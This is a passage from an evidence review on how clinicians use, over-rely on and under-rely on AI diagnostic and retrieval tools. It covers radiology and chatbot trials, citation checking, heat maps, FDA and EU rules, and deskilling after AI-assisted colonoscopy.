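Click logs cannot show when clinicians read the advice but give it too little weight. The best measurement of this comes from an experiment with an older kind of AI, a 2019 image classifier that gave a probability for each abnormality on a chest X-ray. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients with and without this program. The researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

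The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the program's, so they had not ignored it. Only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own reading)

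The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the disease than among those without it. For someone who combined the evidence correctly, b and d would both equal 1. In the version that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of disease, and the AI provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct estimate is now 79%. A radiologist using the weights from the experiment would only go up to 46%, and might still decide that the patient is probably healthy.

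Giving the AI's predictions too little weight would make them less useful, but it wouldn't make radiologists less accurate than they are without AI. The radiologists did become less accurate when the AI's predictions were uncertain, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a different error. The AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, so some of the AI's evidence is already part of the radiologist's opinion. The radiologists seem to have treated all of the AI's evidence as new.

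A radiologist who compares the AI's estimate with the usual rate of a disease can revise their own estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease, a radiologist gives one patient a 40% chance of having it, and the AI gives 30%. Suppose also that 35% of patients with this pair of estimates have the disease. The radiologist should then lower their estimate from 40% to 35%. But if they compare the AI's 30% with the usual 10%, it looks like new evidence for the disease. With the weights from the experiment, their estimate rises to 50%.

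In 22.5% of the assessments, the model predicted a shift in the wrong direction, and in these cases the radiologists did become less accurate with the AI. They improved when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. Their results support this only if radiologists can't learn to combine the evidence better. The AI output in the experiment consisted only of probabilities for two broad groups of abnormalities, and the researchers caution that the conclusion may not hold for generative AI.

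Similar-case retrieval could lead radiologists to give the retrieved cases too much weight or too little. A radiologist who has already noticed haze on a scan may treat ten retrieved scans with haze as ten new reasons to suspect a disease, although the search found them because of that same haze. Another radiologist may glance at the retrieved scans and barely change their mind, even though the verified diagnoses attached to them are new information.

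### When a chatbot outscored the physicians who used it

Physicians using a chatbot can also score lower than the chatbot does alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a general chatbot, as well as ordinary references, and the other half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

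All 22 physicians whose transcripts the researchers could save had used the chatbot, so non-use can't explain the result. The trial did not test whether physicians saw good answers and dismissed them.

Some of the gap may come from how the physicians used GPT-4. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt they used when testing the chatbot alone, whereas nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used a language model at most once before. The scoring may also have favoured the chatbot. Physicians earned points for writing down evidence for and against each of three diagnoses, which a chatbot can do without getting tired or running out of time. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, but this estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30.

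The same research group got a better result with treatment decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomized 92 physicians to answer questions about five cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that covers both trials, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) but spent about 119 seconds longer on each case. Some of the improvement could come from the extra time rather than the advice.

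Physicians do revise their decisions when shown advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The physicians made decisions about the patient's risk and treatment, then revised them after receiving advice from GPT-4.

This paper came out after the diagnostic trial, but its experiment was done earlier. The preprint, *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, appeared two days before that trial began in November 2023. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, but every physician got the advice. Because no group reconsidered its answers without the advice, this experiment cannot show how many of the changes physicians would have made on reflection alone.

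Even with newer models, physicians still leave some of a chatbot's suggestions unused, as those with access to GPT-5.4 did in the NOHARM study.

### Why ignoring good advice is becoming more costly

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 60 of 100 difficult cases right, and a tool makes its errors independently of the doctor's. If the tool is right 70% of the time, it will be right in 28 of the 40 cases the doctor gets wrong, and wrong in 18 of the 60 the doctor gets right. A doctor who ignores it misses 28 possible corrections but avoids 18 possible mistakes. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the doctor misses 36 possible corrections and avoids only 6 possible mistakes. Doctors therefore need much better reasons to reject advice from a more accurate tool.

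AI working alone has improved a lot since GPT-4. In a 2026 study in Science, Brodeur and colleagues compared physicians with OpenAI's o1, first released in 2024, on tasks that included reading a messy patient chart and deciding what to do next. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that the AI outperformed physicians and is now good enough to justify clinical trials.

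In October 2026, Microsoft published in *Science* even larger differences in accuracy between its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard New England Journal of Medicine cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

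These results make it harder to defend habitually ignoring AI, but they don't show how many errors it would prevent in a hospital. Brodeur and colleagues used past cases, and Microsoft used simulated ones. Someone had already written down the patient's story, and nobody had to wait for a test or decide whether a frightened patient had misunderstood a question. Journals also select cases because they are unusual, so generalists probably do much better with their ordinary patients, which leaves fewer errors for AI to correct.

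The results also provide little evidence about weaker tools. In the ALLIANCE trial, the answer tool's first diagnosis was no better than that of physicians with ordinary references, so ignoring it would not have made diagnoses worse on average. Hospitals should therefore measure a tool's accuracy on their own patients before treating low use as a problem.

### The extra work of searching

A retrieval tool usually takes more effort to use than a tool that states an answer, because the clinician has to start a search and compare the results. In the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, participants took about 12 seconds longer with similar images than with stated probabilities. For a clinician who sees 60 patients a day, that adds up to 12 minutes, and real scans take longer to compare than small photographs of skin.

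Clinicians also have to feel unsure enough to search. The Berlin radiologists working without the search tool were wrong about a fifth of the time even when they saw no need to look anything up. Confident mistakes are therefore the least likely to prompt a search, although they may be the ones that seeing a similar case would help most.

Doctors may also think that these tools are for other clinicians. *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* (2022) reports interviews with emergency physicians who tried a tool that lists suggested diagnoses. They tended not to think they would benefit from it themselves, and they disagreed about whether it was suitable even for learners. They also wanted evidence about how the tool worked and whether it improved outcomes.

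Hospitals could run the search automatically and show the results only when they conflict with the radiologist's draft diagnosis. The radiologist wouldn't have to start a search, and the results could catch some mistakes the radiologist feels sure about. But clinicians can ignore automatic warnings too, as they did in a Kenyan trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Warnings can also increase mental workload, as sepsis alerts did in one study in the 2026 review of the subject, though the review rated the evidence on decision support as very uncertain.

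Clinicians are willing to make the effort to search when the search replaces a slower one. Most OpenEvidence users return from one month to the next, and the patient record tool Scout saved time in the trial by Gao and colleagues. In both cases, the clinician already has a question and would otherwise look through articles or old notes. Similar-case retrieval is most likely to gain regular users in the same situation, when a radiologist is puzzled by a scan and about to open a textbook.

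## Whether sources and similar cases help clinicians catch errors

Retrieval can make a language model more accurate, but for the strongest models its main benefit may now be that it lets clinicians check the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda and colleagues, compared five models with and without CORA, a retrieval system for dermatology. This tested the value of a library directly, which the comparisons of commercial tools did not. On case reports published after the models' training, retrieval raised the accuracy of the weakest model, Gemma 3, from 37.5% to 60.2%. The strongest, GPT-5, improved only from 77.1% to 80.5%, and from 92.7% to 93.0% on multiple-choice questions.

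A model that is right 93% of the time still gets about one question in 14 wrong. Supporters of retrieval argue that clinicians who can see the sources will catch such errors. The argument has four premises:

1. The tool shows the evidence behind its advice.
2. Clinicians look at this evidence.
3. They can tell when it does not support the advice.
4. They then correct the decision.

All four conditions must hold for a clinician to catch a given wrong answer. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, clinicians would catch 41% of the errors.

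### Does the tool show relevant evidence?

Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians judged that 60.6% of the cited passages supported the answer. For 80.2% of the questions, most of the physicians who rated the passages judged that at least one supported the answer.

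Clinicians would probably see weaker supporting evidence in practice. The study used only the 45.5% of questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found within three rounds of searching as sufficient. Doctors will also ask questions that don't meet this standard, and a tool that answers them anyway will have less evidence to show.

Similar images can also fail as evidence because some programs choose a diagnosis first and then display only images of that diagnosis. If such a program wrongly labels the hazy, meshed chest CT as idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, it will show the radiologist several scans of fibrosis and none of the allergic lung disease the patient has. These scans cannot contradict the label. An ordinary similar-case search ranks scans by resemblance, so it can return scans with conflicting diagnoses.

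Even excellent sources cannot show a doctor what an answer left out, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study. To notice a missing drug or test, a doctor needs another list to compare with the tool's answer, such as a plan written before seeing its advice.

### Do clinicians look, and can they tell?

There is little evidence on how often clinicians look at sources when they don't have to. Physicians in the CORA study had to rate every passage before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. Participants in the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues enlarged the similar images less and less often, which may mean that voluntary checking declines over time.

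*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* measured attention more directly. Intensive care physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed the data of simulated patients with sepsis, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, sometimes an unsafe one, with an explanation. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not noticeably longer at their explanations. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong without turning to the explanation to find out what.

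When physicians do read the sources, their judgement is useful but far from reliable. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions in the CORA study. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | CORA's answer was right | CORA's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters found a supporting citation | 143 | 11 |
| Most raters found none | 25 | 13 |

Thirteen of the 24 wrong answers lacked support, but so did 25 right answers, so a doctor who distrusted every unsupported answer would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of them. The other 11 wrong answers looked well supported. The physicians could not reliably tell a passage that answered the question from one that was only on the right subject.

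The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. The researchers told them to ignore whether they agreed with the answer, but physicians who already found it convincing may have rated the passages more generously.

### Following the right advice and rejecting the wrong advice

To judge the fourth premise, researchers have to count good and bad decisions separately for right and wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The numbers in this table are from the CORA study and cover the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both:

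| | Physician ended with the right answer | Physician ended with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | Followed it: appropriate reliance (110) | Did not follow it: under-reliance (61) |
| Advice was wrong | Did not follow it: appropriate reliance (31) | Followed it: over-reliance (17) |

*Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) gives two rates that summarize such a table. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice clinicians followed, here 110 of 171, or 64%. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice they resisted, here 31 of 48, or 65%.

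The two rates are almost equal, but the physicians lost 61 right answers through under-reliance and only 17 through over-reliance, because CORA was usually right when they disagreed with it. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, it would have been about 87.5%.

Physicians were more willing to follow both right and wrong advice when they saw a supporting citation. They adopted right advice in 93 of 121 cases with a citation, compared with 17 of 50 without one. They resisted wrong advice in 92% of 25 cases without a citation, but in only 35% of 23 cases with one. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were few cases and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic, or with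 no passages at all, which would show how much the appearance of support matters by itself.

The same counts are more discouraging for another 44 decisions, in which both the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were wrong. The physician never ended with the right answer in these cases, despite having relevant medical text to read, although the passages may not always have contained it.

An average can also hide the effect of wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists' accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point with an AI that did not use retrieval. Accuracy rose by 3 points when the AI's advice was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong.

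### When a remedy only moves the errors

Suppose doctors disagree with a tool in 200 cases. The tool is right in 100 of them, and the doctors are right in the other 100. The doctors follow 70 of the tool's right suggestions and 40 of its wrong ones. The hospital then adds a warning that the tool makes mistakes and that doctors should check its sources.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
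|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70 | 55 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 40 | 25 |
| Right decisions in total | 130 | 130 |

With the warning, over-reliance fell by 15 cases and under-reliance rose by 15, so the doctors made as many mistakes as before. They became more suspicious in general but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Measuring only automation bias would make the warning look like a success.

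With a more accurate tool, the same warning would lead to fewer right decisions. If the tool were right in 160 of the 200 disagreements, which is close to the mix in the CORA study, the doctors would make 136 right decisions before the warning and 118 after it. The warning could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice is much more dangerous than rejecting right advice, for example when the tool recommends a risky operation. Researchers should report both kinds of error so that hospitals can weigh them when deciding whether to use the warning.

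### Heat maps and biased predictions

The best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from AI errors is a 2023 JAMA experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Clinicians judged from a description and a chest X-ray whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions made their diagnoses less accurate. Some clinicians also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI's prediction.

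One of the biased models favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A clinician could in principle notice from the heat map that the model was relying on parts of the image that had little to do with pneumonia.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with a heat map. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from the biased predictions. The unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them.

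Later results for heat maps are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants decided how urgently patients with glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, needed to see a specialist. They agreed with the AI's wrong predictions 77% of the time when they saw only the prediction, and 92% of the time when they also saw which facts about the patient had influenced it. But each participant saw only one wrong prediction, so this result could depend heavily on which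 cases were chosen.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about retrieval. A heat map shows where a program found its evidence but not what the evidence means, whereas a retrieval system provides material that clinicians can examine themselves, such as an old scan to compare with the new one or a guideline to read.

### Similar images next to a stated diagnosis

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested whether images help physicians check an AI's diagnosis. They showed 12 chest X-rays to each of 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. For some X-rays, the physicians saw the AI's diagnosis next to four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as having the same diagnosis.

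| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four example images | 69% | 27% |

The example images did not help physicians catch the AI's errors. They didn't make physicians less accurate either, but the X-rays that the AI got wrong were so hard that physicians were right on only 24% of them without the AI, which left little room for wrong advice to do harm. The confidence interval for the bottom right figure runs from 12% to 43%, so the study could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

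*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They saw the AI's prediction alone or with one of three additions: a heat map, similar images that all carried the predicted diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. Wrong predictions had little effect on the physicians' accuracy with any of these. In an MIT news article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe takes this to mean that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

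The physicians may well be good at resisting bad advice, but this test is weak evidence of it, because they named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases without AI. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If they would also have been right on 11.5% of those cases without AI, the wrong predictions could have changed only about 44 right answers across all 153 physicians, or about 11 for each type of display. The researchers' view does have some support, since medical students followed the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

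In Xu and colleagues' other experiment, which had higher stakes, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Without AI, they were right 69.7% of the time.

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
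| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

In this study too, participants trusted the AI more when its answers came with more supporting material, whether those answers were right or wrong. Similar images did not protect participants from wrong predictions, although the images seem to have been less persuasive than fluent text. Clinicians know more about skin than these participants did, so the numbers do not apply to them. But the study gives no reason to think that images chosen to match the AI's answer protect against its errors.

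The argument for similar-case retrieval is stronger when a search can return conflicting cases, but none of this work tests that kind of search, and evidence on it is still missing.

### Showing how the tool did on similar cases

A tool could also use similar cases to show how often it has been right on them. Next to a diagnosis of fibrosis, a radiologist might read that the tool was right on 62 of the 100 most similar past scans, although it is right on 90% of scans overall. The radiologist would then know to examine this scan more closely.

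*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 272 ordinary US adults, not clinicians. They used facts such as education and working hours to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's predictions were right 80% of the time.

The researchers trained a second, simpler program on the AI's past mistakes to estimate where it was likely to fail. This program sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right for the relevant group. Participants guessed correctly 78.0% of the time without AI, 79.0% with the AI's prediction alone, and 79.6% when they also knew the AI's overall accuracy, but neither gain was significant. The average rose to 81.5% when participants saw the AI's accuracy for similar people.

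However, participants who instead saw an ordinary confidence score, a number estimating how likely each prediction was to be correct, did just as well (82.5%). Both kinds of information helped participants reject wrong predictions when the number was low. When a wrong prediction came with a high number, both groups followed it more often than people who saw only the prediction.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, applies these results to physicians and goes further than the original data support. According to its abstract, information about accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original report, that information made people more likely to follow the AI in those cases. The increase was slightly smaller than with a confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

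The idea still deserves a trial with clinicians. Participants in the income experiment learned after every guess whether they had been right. The trial should not give this immediate feedback, because doctors often wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes never find out.

### AI as a first or second opinion

If doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the tool's, they have something to compare it with. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order matters. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions and no retrieval. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other answered first. The software then summarized where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

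Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered before they did, 82% when it answered after them, and 75% when they used only ordinary references. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The 75% used for comparison comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI as a second opinion. Some of their improvement may come from thinking about the case again. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so this effect can't be separated from the effect of the AI.

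The trial also doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong, because the researchers planted no errors. A second opinion from the AI may sometimes do harm. After physicians saw its analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, or about 8%. Xu and colleagues also found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders. But with AI-written explanations, the share of primary care physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output first.

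Asking physicians to answer first also has a drawback, because the model tends to repeat a diagnosis it has already seen. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this happened even though the model had instructions to disregard the physician's view. Developers could solve the problem by running the model on the case alone and showing its answer only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis. The two opinions would then be independent, so a disagreement between them would be informative.

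One physician in the trial caught an error. The AI had described a patient as having a fever, and the physician pointed out that the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), which is below the usual threshold. The mistake was visible in the patient's own data, so a link to a medical paper would not have helped.

### What recurs across 45 studies

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The reviewers counted anything meant to explain or support the AI's advice as an explanation, so these results come from very different displays.

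Studies most consistently find that wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy. In three studies, explanations lowered it further by persuading clinicians to accept errors. In two others, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, as expected if explanations help clinicians check advice. Explanations can therefore expose errors, but nobody can yet reliably predict when they will.

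Expertise seems to help, although the evidence is limited. Two studies found that experts followed wrong advice less often than other clinicians, and one found the same for clinicians who were more confident in their own ability. Explanations of a particular prediction worked better than general descriptions of how a model works, which fits the income experiment, where overall accuracy figures did poorly.

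Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only three used large language models. The second premise, that clinicians look at the evidence, is the most likely to be false on a busy ward, and surveys and simulations are a poor way to test it.

### The same argument in US and European law

US law relies on a version of the checking argument. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software for health professionals has not counted as a medical device, so companies can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces its text. Software must meet four criteria:

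1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion appears to exclude similar-case retrieval from the exemption, since the FDA says that software that takes a medical image as input remains a device. A radiologist can inspect a retrieved scan more easily than most other kinds of evidence, but this does not affect the exemption.

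Answer tools have a better chance of qualifying for exemption from the FDA's device rules. The FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that match a patient's details to guidelines or published papers. The agency also says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But the doctor may need to check whether only one option is appropriate.

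For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's method, data and test results, and a warning when patient information is missing. The agency says automation bias grows when people have no time to consider other information, so it holds that software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may qualify for leniency, while one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not.

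*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has moved the rule about urgency from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time critical". The rule also depends on which decisions a company intends its software for, so a tool for routine care can still qualify even though a doctor with two minutes between patients may have no more time to read sources than one in an emergency. In the CORA study, physicians had an estimated 75 to 110 seconds per question to answer, read the sources, rate them and answer again.

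A larger weakness is that the guidance relies on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation, while the experiments suggest that many would still accept wrong advice after doing so. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test usability. It could reasonably recommend a test that includes some wrong answers, and ask companies to report how often clinicians caught them and how often they rejected right ones.

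The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose advice clinicians can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, however clearly it shows its sources. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Companies must have an outside body assess products in these classes before selling them. Prof. Valmed got its CE mark through this process, but physicians in the ALLIANCE trial still followed much of its wrong advice.

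## Whether regular use strengthens or weakens clinicians' own skill

Clinicians rely on what they already know when they check a tool's answer against its sources. They should catch more of its errors over time if regular use adds to that knowledge, and fewer if it erodes it. There is almost no direct evidence of either effect for retrieval tools, and the best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a colonoscopy tool that does not retrieve information.

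### Telling help, learning and loss apart

Clinicians may perform better while using a tool, as they do in most reader studies of similar images. They may also learn skills they keep without it, or get worse at working alone because they no longer practise. A resident who used a tool daily for a year could diagnose more scans correctly during that time and still end up less skilled than colleagues who never had it.

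To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the tool for several months. Everyone would take a test without the tool at the start, and another on new cases a few weeks after the period ended. Here are some invented results, as percentages of correct diagnoses:

| Group | First test, no tool | During the study | Final test, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
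| Residents with the tool | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Residents without it | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Experienced doctors with the tool | 85% | 90% | 81% |
| Experienced doctors without it | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The experienced doctors lost 4 points of unaided accuracy. The residents with the tool improved by 5 points, half as much as the residents without it. Without that comparison group, the improvement would have looked like a benefit of the tool. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a 2026 perspective article, uses the term "never-skilling" for trainees who fail to develop a skill because AI does the difficult part for them.

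*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar effect outside medicine. In an experiment, high-school students with unrestricted generative AI did better at mathematics practice, but worse than a group without AI once they had to work alone. A tutoring version that guided the students largely prevented this harm, so the kind of help may matter as much as the amount.

### Why similar cases might teach

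Radiologists learn partly from atlases, which show typical images of each disease. Haubold and colleagues compare their search software to a book that opens at the right page. A resident may go years without seeing a patient with a particular rare lung disease, but a search can bring up several examples with verified diagnoses in seconds. The resident still has to decide which resemblances matter, which is the skill they need to practise.

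In 2011, *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* proposed a training system for radiology residents that would run inside the hospital's own software but play no part in routine diagnosis. That separation makes sense because residents in a training session can commit to a diagnosis and then find out whether it was right. In daily work, a retrieved scan shows what an earlier patient had, but the resident may never learn what the current patient had.

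The argument also assumes that residents compare the images. If they instead adopt the most common diagnosis among the results, as the readers in the Zurich skin study seem to have done, they get little practice in judging resemblance. Health professionals who filled in a questionnaire expected Sotomayor and colleagues' search system to be very useful for education, but the questionnaire did not test learning.

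### What residents learned in the lung CT studies

The lung CT studies mostly measured performance with the software present. Pogarell and colleagues conclude from their students' large gains that doctors need much less experience to diagnose most of these diseases with the software. That may be true even if the students did not become more skilled themselves. The students also named the main pattern on each scan, such as honeycombing, and were right 60.0% of the time without the software and 83.3% with it. A third reading without the software would have shown whether they could now recognize the patterns on their own.

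Böttcher and colleagues included a "learning arm", in which two residents read the same 14 scans twice and could use the software whenever they liked. They got 15 of 28 readings right each time. The typical time per scan fell from 159 to 102.5 seconds, and the software's first result matched a pattern in the marked region more often (14 of 15 searches, up from 14 of 18). The residents may have become better at using the software, or they may have remembered the scans.

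Haubold and colleagues found a similar change in speed. Their residents took 34% longer per scan with the software in the first half of the cases, but only 7% longer in the second half.

The closest thing to a test of lasting learning is an extra reading that the three Essen residents did without the software a year later, which showed no significant improvement. But they had used the software for only 50 scans and received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn. They had also had a year of ordinary training in between, and there was no comparison group.

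### Trainees tested after learning with AI

Trials of AI as a teaching aid come closer to the right design, though the AI in them names a diagnosis or gives feedback and does not search for similar cases. One of the more detailed trials is *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 12 trainees and 12 junior radiologists to learn to recognize cleft lip and palate on fetal ultrasound scans with or without AI.

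Each week for four weeks, the participants studied 20 cases and then took an exam on 300 other cases, of which 200 were the same every week and 100 were new. During training, the AI group also saw the program's diagnosis and boxes around the important structures. This group appears to have taken the exams without the AI, since the researchers describe it as part of the training phase only.

On the new cases, the junior radiologists who had trained with AI were right 97.12% of the time, compared with 95.81% for those who had not (p = 0.01), or about three errors per 100 cases instead of four. The trainees scored 90.92% with AI training and 89.50% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

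The AI did no visible harm to learning in this study and may have helped a little. But each group had only six people, and the first exam came after the first training session, so if one group happened to be better from the start, its lead would look like an effect of the AI.

Other results are mixed. *AI-driven intelligent training enhances clinical competence in oncology residency*, a 2026 randomized trial, found that residents who had trained with an AI programme scored 91.2% on a test of retained skills three months later, compared with 76.8% for the control group. This would be good evidence of lasting learning if the residents took the test without AI. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 12 randomized trials, found that AI-assisted training was better for surgical and other invasive procedures, with no significant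 difference for assessment and diagnosis.

All of these trials used AI in planned lessons. A resident with ten patients waiting has much more reason to take the answer and move on, so the results may not carry over to everyday use.

### The colonoscopy study

The main evidence that experienced doctors lose skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

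At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marked possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. It was not a retrieval system. From then on, whether the tool was on depended on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it, excluding the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

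| | Before, without AI (795 patients) | After, without AI (648 patients) | After, with AI (734 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Average adenomas per patient | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Average advanced adenomas per patient | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points, excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for patients' sex, age group and alarm symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

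Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. This differs somewhat from losing a skill through disuse. The doctors still did hundreds of colonoscopies without AI in those three months, so they had plenty of practice. Effort could drop within weeks and recover as quickly, while a skill built up over 27 years should fade slowly.

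### Other explanations for the fall

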